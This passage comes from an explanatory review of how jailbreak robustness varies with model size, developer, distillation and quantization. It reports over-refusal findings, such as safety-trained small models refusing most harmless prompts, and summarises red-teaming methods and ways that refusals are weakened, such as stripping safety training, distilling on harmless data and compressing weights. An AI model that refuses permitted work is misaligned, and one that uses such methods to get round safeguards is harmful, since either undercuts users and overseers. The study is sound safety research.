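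Robustness varied more by developer than by release date. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models were as robust as their successors. The expert found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but found a similar or greater number in the other four areas. Timm and colleagues attribute the robustness of the strongest systems to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They didn't measure how much any developer had spent.

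Some attacks could still work on Claude and GPT models despite the zeros. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 working ones could exist. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. One such attack, Franco's adaptive search, got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests.

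Fable 5 may also have benefited from when it was tested. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic made it available again on 1 July, with the problem addressed, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later.

The automated judge's errors made the 75% threshold stricter in practice. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. At these error rates, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75% on average. In biology, the judge missed about a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The miss rate is probably lower for the most effective jailbreaks, since otherwise fewer would have passed. Still,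 the judge's misses make Grok 4.5's zero in biology weaker evidence of improvement.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that capability protects a model. The researchers had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets. The attackers used four published methods, such as rewriting a refused request or escalating over several turns. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse to take part.

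Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded the ASR of its best method. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often. ASR fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and rapidly once the target's score exceeded it.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a capability gap, δ. If *a* is the attacker's exam score as a fraction and *t* is the target's:

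$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

They then fitted a straight line between the gap and the log-odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\delta + b$$

For the typical target, *k* was 1.73 and *b* was −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 5% against a target that scores 85%.

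The same formula suggests that an old model can become more fragile without changing, because attackers become more capable. If the attacker's score rises from 62% to 80%, its success rate against the target that scores 40% rises from 68% to 91%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

The curve is less informative about differences among small models, because most capable attackers are far ahead of all of them and the predicted ASR flattens near 100%. In this range, a model's ability to follow the attack may matter more than its ability to recognise it, as seemed to be true of some jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' survey.

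Safety training could also account for part of the trend. The most capable targets were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also invest heavily in safety. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the computing power spent on safety training might be a better measure of a target's defences, but developers rarely disclose it. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety instructions in its system message, and more capable models may have followed them better.

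The three sizes of Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 8B were much more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left these four models out when fitting the overall trend. They suspect that Llama 2's training made it refuse too much, and that Llama 3 8B had been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the overall trend. Heavy safety training can evidently make up for a lack of capability, at least against these attacks, but some of that robustness may have come with over-refusal.

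### An earlier result in the opposite direction

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including 0.81 for a test of truthfulness and 0.79 for a test of how well answers match human preferences. A developer could therefore improve its safety results just by training a more capable model. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

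Jailbreaks were an exception. Ren and colleagues scored each model's safety by the share of attacks that failed. For three types of jailbreak, this score's correlations with capability were −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43, so more capable models tended to be somewhat less safe. Panfilov and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with theirs, but with safety scored this way, the relationship is the opposite. The evidence is fairly weak, because with 26 models a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and only the −0.43 correlation reaches that.

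Differences in safety training could explain why the two studies disagree. Llama 2 7B had one of the lower capability scores in Ren and colleagues' study, well below Mistral 7B and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. Llama 2 was also among the unusually robust models in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, while Mistral 7B has done badly in several other tests. If a sample includes a weak model family with heavy safety training and a capable one with light safety training, capability and robustness can be negatively correlated even if capability itself improves robustness. Ren and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the correlation clearly depends a good deal on which models the sample includes.

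### Model attackers and human experts

Panfilov and colleagues' results are compatible with the Institute's because the attackers were very different. A language model with 25 attempts has a fixed level of skill and starts afresh with each request, whereas an expert can spend hours studying a system, invent a new kind of attack and reuse it on later requests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn this way and that their four methods don't cover everything a person might try.

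They nevertheless forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models, representing a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. By their formula, this person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model and on about 11% against one that scores 95%. An exam score is a doubtful measure of skill at jailbreaking. Even among the model attackers, success was more closely related to scores on the social science parts of the exam than on the science and mathematics parts. People's ability to attack also isn't fixed, because they can use new models to help.

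Davies recalls that when he first worked on jailbreaks, people similarly thought smarter models might understand the situation well enough to refuse, but his team has still broken every system it has tested. Most likely, capability gives some protection against weak or hurried attackers, but resisting experts takes deliberate work by developers. To test this, researchers would need to have both kinds of attacker try to break the same models, with and without their outer safeguards.

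### Large and small versions from one developer

Researchers can also compare the versions of a model that a single developer sells at different prices. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 together in July 2026. Sol is the flagship, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts but describes Terra and Luna as smaller.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resisting instructions planted in search results and the output of other tools, where 1 is perfect.

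| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.897 |

The mid-sized version did best, and the smallest was only slightly behind the flagship. All three did far better than GPT-5.4, so generation mattered much more than size. OpenAI used known types of attack, which may have been part of the newer models' training, so they may have improved less against unfamiliar ones. But all three versions could benefit from the same training, which is one way a developer's work on a flagship can also protect its smaller models.

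The larger models were still generally better at completing complex tasks without overwriting a user's data, and they made fewer factual errors. These results fit the gaps between larger and smaller models in most tests of instruction adherence.

Anthropic's results also suggest that some differences persist. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model from June 2026, that the model did worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models on a broad assessment of alignment, which includes resistance to misuse. In tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that the larger Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. Opus 5 may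 be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two models' refusals of harmless requests were measured in different tests.

An outside index shows little advantage for larger models. In August 2026, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from a company that sells security products, gave these security scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Security score | Average performance |
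|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.62 | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.68 | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 92.37 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.68 | 17.6% |

Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model here, scored almost as high as Fable although it performed less than half as well. Both small GPT models scored lower than every Claude model. This pattern favours the developer over size as an explanation, but incompetence or over-refusal could also produce a high score. Small differences in score are weak evidence, since Opus 5 scored lower, at 93.05, in another edition of F5's table.

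Models from the same developer may not be tested equally. OpenAI estimated how often Sol would produce disallowed content in real conversations by having it respond to samples of past conversations, but didn't do this for Terra or Luna. Such checks can reveal problems that ordinary benchmarks miss. A smaller model may share the flagship's training data and still have its own weaknesses that no one has tested for.

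### Safeguards outside the model

Hosted versions can also differ in the safeguards that run alongside them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra run with activation classifiers, separate programs that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer as it is being written. OpenAI doesn't list these classifiers for Luna. It treats all three versions as highly capable in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but adapts the safeguards to what each can do.

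It is reasonable for developers to focus a limited safety budget on more capable models, since jailbreaking one can do more damage. But a small model may then be easier to break because its developer decided that it needed less protection. An outside tester would see fragility increase as size falls, even if the smaller model had learned to refuse just as well as the larger one.

OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks without these outer safeguards, whereas FAR.AI attacked the systems through the companies' public interfaces, with any safeguards in place, so results for the same model can differ greatly. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Sol was only about as robust as GPT-5.5. Its clean record on the leaderboard may be largely due to the programs around it, and a comparison of the models alone could place it closer to Grok and Gemini.

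OpenAI says that its outer safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as earlier ones did, but that they can also hinder legitimate users. Users may therefore not get an answer even if the model itself rarely over-refuses. OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Even a simple system message affects how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled them better on Anthropic's website, where the system message includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system message. A business that builds a product on the model has to add similar instructions itself.

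Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable 5 to trusted organisations as Claude Mythos, without the safeguards. The two have the same parameters and capability, so any difference in what they will help with comes from the safeguards. Someone who downloads a small open model is in a similar position to a Mythos user, except that Anthropic hasn't vetted them. The open model's refusals depend on what its developer trained into the weights, unless the person running it adds a filter.

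## Distillation experiments

Many small models get part of their skill from a larger one through distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as training a second model on an original model's outputs so that it acquires the original's knowledge and capabilities. The second model can become much more skilled this way, but it may not refuse the requests the original refuses.

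### How distillation works

The developer chooses a set of prompts, has the teacher answer them and often filters out bad answers. The student, usually an existing smaller model, then trains on what remains. It can learn from the text alone, which amounts to SFT with the teacher's answers as examples. It can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. If the teacher gives 60% to a token that begins a refusal and 40% to one that begins an answer, the probabilities show how close the decision was, which a written refusal would not. Some companies keep these probabilities private, so outsiders have only the text.

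Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combine example answers with a teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

Training minimizes the total loss, $\mathcal{L}$. The first term falls as the student gives higher probability to the example answers, and the second falls as its probabilities approach the teacher's. With α set to 0.5, the two terms have equal weight. Neither term rewards refusing unless the data contains refusals.

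If every prompt is harmless, the student's training data may contain no refusals. Training the student to answer every prompt may also overwrite refusals it learned earlier. If the teacher sometimes answers harmful requests, those answers become training examples, so the student may reproduce the mistake or even amplify it.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger models into three safety-trained students from the same families. The data consisted of 11,435 ordinary instructions, such as asking which percussion instruments are easy to learn. They trained one version of each student with its chat template, whose markers show where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and another on the same text without the markers. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, with both versions tested using the chat template.

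| Student | Test | Before | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |

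All three student models became less safe when trained with the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse partly in response to the chat markers, and that training on thousands of helpful answers after those markers weakens the association.

The models' activations fit this explanation. A model's "refusal direction" is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After training with the chat template, this direction's similarity to the original was only 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 means unchanged, compared with at least 0.97 after training on plain text.

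Plain-text training may hide some of the damage, though. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the chat markers, and when the researchers also tested without them, the plain-text Gemma student complied with 40.99% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.92% for the original model. The plain-text Qwen student reached 57.65%, slightly worse than the one trained with the chat template.

Fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on the dataset's own answers, with no teacher, raised its SORRY-Bench rate to 53.18%, about as high as distillation did. This suggests that distillation weakens safety mainly by overwriting the model's refusals, rather than by passing on the teacher's flaws.

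The researchers also fine-tuned the larger models in the same way. The rate for Gemma 2 9B rose from 12.05% to 46.36%. The odds increased about sixfold, as they did for the 2-billion-parameter version. On HarmBench, the odds roughly doubled for both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In these comparisons, the smaller models ended up less safe mainly because they started out less safe.

### A medical model copied from safe answers

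In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) asked whether someone could copy a medical model's skills without its refusals. They sent 48,000 medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B and trained a Llama 3 8B student on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. The training data contained no harmful requests.

They then tested the models on 50 harmful medical prompts, such as requests for a forged prescription. A classifier marked 86% of the student's replies as unsafe, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for Llama 3 8B before distillation. On 5,000 machine-written variations, the rates were 65.28%, 48.88% and 47.66% respectively. The unsafe rate seemed to rise with more of the same harmless training data, from 76% for a student trained on 5,000 answers to 86% for one trained on 10,000.

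The student had learned to answer medical questions directly, and the harmful prompts were medical questions too. But the teacher, Meditron, was itself a poor example of safe behaviour, and its results are hard to interpret. Jahan and Sun report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the 50 prompts, yet the classifier marked 66% of its replies as unsafe. Either the classifier marked many replies as unsafe even though they avoided answering, or one of the measures is wrong.

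Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers reliably while safety doesn't, but their evidence that the skill transfers is weak. On harmless questions, the student's answers scored 0.42 for similarity in meaning to those of its teacher, Meditron, while the original Llama model's answers scored 0.50. The experiment shows that training on harmless answers can make a model less safe, but not that the student became a good copy of Meditron.

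### Refusals from a careful teacher

Adding harmful requests and a cautious teacher's replies looks like the obvious remedy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried it with OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of their test prompts. They:

1. took about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages;
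2. collected o1-mini's replies;
3. paired each prompt with its reply;
4. fine-tuned three students on the pairs;
5. tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, including some in languages absent from the training data.

The table gives the share of unsafe replies. The last column is for students that trained only on simple refusals.

| Student | Before | All of the teacher's replies | Simple refusals only |
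|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate more than quadrupled. Qwen's rose less, but did so consistently across repeated training runs, while Llama's change was small enough to be chance. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.85 to 8.43 percentage points, although the smallest student overall worsened the most.

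Zhang and colleagues propose three causes, giving most weight to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned before. The student models' scores on a mathematics test did fall, by about 5 to 8 percentage points. They also suggest that distillation amplified o1-mini's small failure rate, but they didn't test this.

They also blame what they call boundary data. About a third of o1-mini's replies were careful answers on sensitive subjects, such as controversial history, rather than plain refusals. A skilled teacher can discuss these subjects without giving dangerous help, but the student may learn only to engage with such requests, and may then do so less carefully.

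The improvement after removing these replies supports that explanation. But keeping only simple refusals would also have removed any harmful answers among the teacher's replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of boundary data from that of the teacher's own mistakes. Mathematics scores still fell by a similar amount, even for the two students that became safer, so forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the loss of safety. The main results don't show whether students trained on simple refusals began to refuse harmless requests.

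Some of the extra failures reflect greater competence. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were irrelevant or didn't form natural sentences. Afterwards, that share fell by about 10 points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by about the same amount.

Other studies give better evidence that students can pick up a teacher's faults. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students that learned to operate software tools from an unsafe teacher became less safe even though the researchers had filtered the data. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, it was 20 points higher than in a control with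 data in the same format. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs. The students' general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary skills test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### DeepSeek's distilled students

DeepSeek trained its distilled reasoning models on answers from a strong teacher, R1, with no documented safety training for the students. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 R1 samples and used no reinforcement learning. R1 itself had gone through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model.

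Wang and colleagues tested student models of two sizes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 27.1% of direct harmful requests and the 7-billion-parameter model with 51.4%. Nearly all their reasoning began with how to answer the question and showed no sign that the models recognised it as harmful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little about safety.

To check whether small size was the cause, they tested two other 1.5-billion-parameter students whose training included explicit reasoning about safety, STAR1-R1-Distill-1.5B and RealSafe-R1-1.5B. Across direct requests and 11 jailbreaks, their attack success rates averaged 6.7% and 1.6%, compared with 28.9% for the ordinary student of the same size. If 1.5 billion parameters were too few to learn to refuse, the two safety-trained students should have failed as well. Small size also can't explain why the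 larger of the two ordinary students did worse on direct requests. Both results suggest that the differences came from what the training data covered.

DeepSeek's ordinary student nevertheless has the fourth-lowest average failure rate of the 59 small models in the survey, although it ranks about the middle on direct requests. It failed on 27.1% of direct requests, and jailbreaks hardly raised that rate. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, complied with only 14.3% of direct requests but had an average failure rate of 43.2%.

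Wang and colleagues stopped every reply after 512 tokens, which may have lowered the measured rates of harmful replies. A reasoning model can use that many tokens before it starts its answer, so the shortened replies may have contained no harmful instructions for the judge to flag. The limit could also have affected the two model sizes differently.

The students also differed in ways other than safety coverage, because separate teams chose the examples and training settings. Wang and colleagues didn't train matched students with and without the safety reasoning. Their comparison includes no harmless requests, so we can't tell how much of the 1.6% comes from refusing too readily.

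### The same safety data, different results

A more recent experiment makes the 6.7% look less typical. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's students on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from a larger teacher. They also had each student write its own safety data. They told a copy of the student that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the replies that a classifier judged safe, and trained the student on those replies without the instruction. The table gives harmful-response rates on HarmBench.

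| DeepSeek student | Built from | Before | STAR-1 data | Its own safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 67.28% | 62.79% | 52.99% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 56.98% | 52.99% | 40.20% |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 52.33% | 21.26% | 27.08% |

Training on STAR-1 barely helped the smallest student, although Wang and colleagues had found that a student of that size was very robust after training on the same kind of data. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may have changed the model too little. The two studies also used different harmful requests. This may be why the smallest student was less safe than the 7-billion-parameter one even before the STAR-1 training, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result.

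The model each student started from probably explains the differences in the table better than the student's size does. Larger students appear to learn more from the same safety data, but STAR-1 also did little for the 7-billion-parameter student, which is almost as large as the 8-billion one.

The student's starting point matters for other data too. Lee and colleagues also used reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1 that earlier researchers had selected as safe. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, this data lowered the failure rates of all three DeepSeek students by 5 to 9 percentage points. But it raised the rates of all four Qwen3 models tested, most sharply for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 4.47% to 38.95%. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also found mixed results in DeepSeek's own distillation. The students were slightly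 worse at identifying risky content than the models they started from, but gave somewhat fewer harmful replies. Distillation can therefore make a student safer if it rarely refused harmful requests beforehand.

The Qwen3 results do show an effect of model size. The next table compares training on immediate refusals with a fixed line of reasoning to training on the student's own safety data. The over-refusal rates come from 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

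| Qwen3 size | Harmful replies before | After fixed refusals | Over-refusal | After its own safety data | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68.44% | 43.85% | 83.6% | 40.37% | 6.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 52.66% | 38.54% | 61.6% | 28.74% | 2.0% |
| 4 billion | 38.21% | 33.06% | 32.0% | 9.63% | 2.8% |
| 8 billion | 35.05% | 24.42% | 37.6% | 9.14% | 1.2% |

After training on fixed refusals, the smallest model refused much more often but had not learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused most harmless prompts and still complied with many harmful ones. The larger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, as we would expect if recognising harm takes capability. Their advantage after training on their own data is harder to interpret, because a more capable model also generates better training examples.

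### Passing on the refusal boundary

Distillation probably passes on skills more easily than a refusal boundary, the line between requests a model answers and those it refuses. Every good answer demonstrates some skill, but the boundary is visible only when the teacher answers one request and refuses a similar one. A dataset containing only harmless questions or only refusals therefore doesn't show where the boundary lies.

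In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when the data contains only refusals. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about elections. They collected the model's own refusals much as Lee and colleagues did, retrying with stronger instructions when it didn't refuse. Without retries, they would have lost about a fifth of the prompts, possibly the hardest ones.

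After training, the model refused 84.75% of the political requests it was meant to refuse, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, its over-refusal rate rose from 2% to 74%.

Adding harmless examples reduced the damage, especially when the student wrote the answers. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's answers with the student's own cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%. Training on pairs of requests about the same topic, one to refuse and one to answer, also helped. On new pairs, wrongful refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of the harmful one fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

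This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who improved their student models by removing examples near the boundary. The results may differ because the pairs place a refusal beside an answer on the same topic, so the student can learn what separates them. In o1-mini's replies, careful answers to dangerous-looking prompts were not paired with refusals on the same topic.

Another approach changes less of the student. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher from a copy of the student by adding a refusal direction to its activations. This teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests, and a student that copied it completely would do the same. They therefore trained the student to match it on only 50 tokens associated with refusing, using 100 harmful prompts.

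For Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and general ability hardly changed. The model still did well on a test of ordinary instructions, so it can't have learned to refuse everything, as the teacher did. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 2.87% to 0.91%. Llama 3.2 3B improved less, from 5.26% to 4.06%, and Llama 3 8B only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The gains followed model family more closely than size, but the researchers also trained the Llama models with a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each training step change the weights less.

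## Compressed models and models on phones

A small model is usually compressed before it runs on a phone. The compressed copy may not refuse the same requests as the original, and it often runs without the filters and monitoring used with hosted models. A model that did well in a laboratory test can therefore be more fragile in use.

### How quantization works

Quantization, the most common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 4 bits per weight, there are 16 of them. A typical method divides the weights into groups of 64 and spaces the 16 values evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group. If the weights in a group range from −0.75 to 0.75, the values are 0.1 apart:

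$$\text{step} = \frac{0.75-(-0.75)}{15} = 0.1$$

A weight of 0.32 lies 10.7 steps above the lowest value, which rounds to 11. The file stores 11, and the model reads it back as −0.75 + 11 × 0.1 = 0.35. In the same way, −0.48 becomes −0.45 and 0.07 becomes 0.05. No weight moves by more than half a step, or 0.05. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error falls to about 0.003.

Storing each group's lowest value and step as well brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. A 3-billion-parameter model then shrinks from 6 gigabytes to about 1.7. AWQ and GPTQ are more careful methods that use sample text to limit the damage. AWQ protects the weights with the most influence on the model's activations, and GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error. Pruning, another kind of compression, removes the weights or larger components that seem to matter least.

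Small changes to a model's weights can affect its refusals far more than its other skills. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) altered 0.19% of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat. The altered model complied with 53% of direct harmful requests, but its accuracy on a short test of general ability fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. Yi and colleagues had found that the unaltered model complied with only 0.6% of requests from the same collection, though they used a different judge. The result shows that a model can lose many of its refusals while scoring almost the same on a test of general ability. It doesn't show that quantization weakens refusals, because Karamat and Chamon picked the weights deliberately, whereas quantization shifts nearly all of them slightly.

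### Conflicting results

Two surveys found that quantization did not make small models less safe. In tests by Wang and colleagues, quantized Qwen2.5 models had slightly lower attack success rates than the originals. AWQ lowered the average rate the most, by 15.9%. This is probably a relative reduction, like another percentage in the same passage. If so, the rate fell by between 6 and 7 percentage points. Yi and colleagues compressed Qwen2.5-1.5B with AWQ and two versions of GPTQ, and also found no clear loss of safety under five jailbreaks.

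Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization compresses the model's activations and so filters out noise that jailbreaks exploit, but this is doubtful because AWQ and GPTQ compress only the weights. The quantized models may instead have been worse at following elaborate attacks, or may have refused more requests of every kind. Neither survey tested them on harmless requests.

Research on phones suggests the opposite. In *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?*, Nakka, Dani and Saxena (2024) compared 16-bit models on a server with 4-bit copies on a smartphone. They sent each model 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline and counted the harmful replies.

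| Model | 16-bit, on a server | 4-bit, on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60 (6.4%) | 88 (9.4%) |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 230 (24.5%) | 302 (32.2%) |
| RedPajama 3B | 10 (1.1%) | 268 (28.5%) |

Nakka and colleagues blame quantization, but the two set-ups also used different software, which can change how a model receives a prompt and selects words. RedPajama's result is especially hard to trust. On one two-answer classification task, the server copy was right 50% of the time and treated both groups of people identically, exactly as a model that always gave the same answer would. The server copy may have barely responded to its prompts, in which case producing only ten harmful replies is no sign of safety.

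The phone copies were also worse at following some instructions. When told to protect personal data, the server copy of Gemma 2B did so, but the phone copy leaked email addresses and passwords. When the conversation contained examples of leaked data, however, the server copy leaked more than the phone copy, giving away each type of data at least 71% of the time.

A follow-up, *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on phones. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 answered more than 80% of direct harmful requests. The researchers didn't test the uncompressed originals this time, so the result shows that some phone models refuse very little, but not that compression is the reason. They also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, so some of those replies may be nonsense.

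### The same model before and after compression

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters with their compressed copies, using the same prompts and settings. The refusal rate fell by at least 12 percentage points in seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, even though the quality of their text held steady or improved. The table shows the change in refusal rate for three of the models.

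| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |

These figures may overstate the losses, because the damaged copies opened their refusals in more varied ways, which a search for standard phrases could miss. When a language model judged the replies instead, the largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Losses of more than 50 points under either method are still too large to dismiss.

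The 1-billion-parameter Llama lost about three times as many points as the 3-billion one. This fits earlier work described in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), in which the safety of smaller models varied more from one quantization method to another. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-2 is nearly as large as Llama 3.2 3B and lost 55.5 points when quantized with GPTQ.

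Kadadekar's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B contradict the two surveys, because the model's AWQ and GPTQ copies wrote worse text and also refused less often. The different tests could explain this, since Kadadekar counted refusals and the surveys counted successful attacks, mostly jailbreaks. A less coherent copy may refuse less and still fail to produce a harmful answer. The copies may also have differed, since AWQ and GPTQ results depend on the software and sample text used for compression.

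In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using plain 4-bit rounding. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% afterwards. It also refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

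Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the same prompts. But when a test supplied the opening of a compliant reply, the compressed copy produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The estimated increase was larger with human labels, at about 19 points, plus or minus roughly 14. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly on either test.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise, changed the refusal rate by several points in some trials but by almost nothing on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect. Halving the errors still lowered Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points, although its predictions of ordinary text barely changed. The direction of the change depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors,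 so researchers cannot predict it from the number of bits or a test of general ability.

This may be why earlier studies disagreed. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often, while Kaya's 4-bit copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The two researchers used different rounding methods and different kinds of request, so both results could be correct. Their results agree on Q4_K_M, a format from the widely used program llama.cpp. It changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points for all of Kadadekar's models and had no significant effect on the two models Kaya tested it on.

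Stronger compression is riskier. With 2-bit files from llama.cpp, Kadadekar saw refusals change by up to 16.4 points. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models for social bias and found that 3-bit copies gave stereotyped answers on 6% to 21% of the items that the full-precision models had answered without bias. The paper suggests simulating rounding errors during safety training so that the model learns to tolerate them. This would need careful testing, because *Preserving Fairness and Safety* notes that an existing method of training with simulated rounding has tended to weaken safety.

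Compression also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. Pal ran the smaller Llama and Qwen models at 4 bits and used hosted copies of the largest. Based on Kadadekar's figures, quantization alone could account for a gap of 20 points or more between two Llama models, while based on Kaya's, it could hide a gap of 10 points.

### What a hosted model has around it

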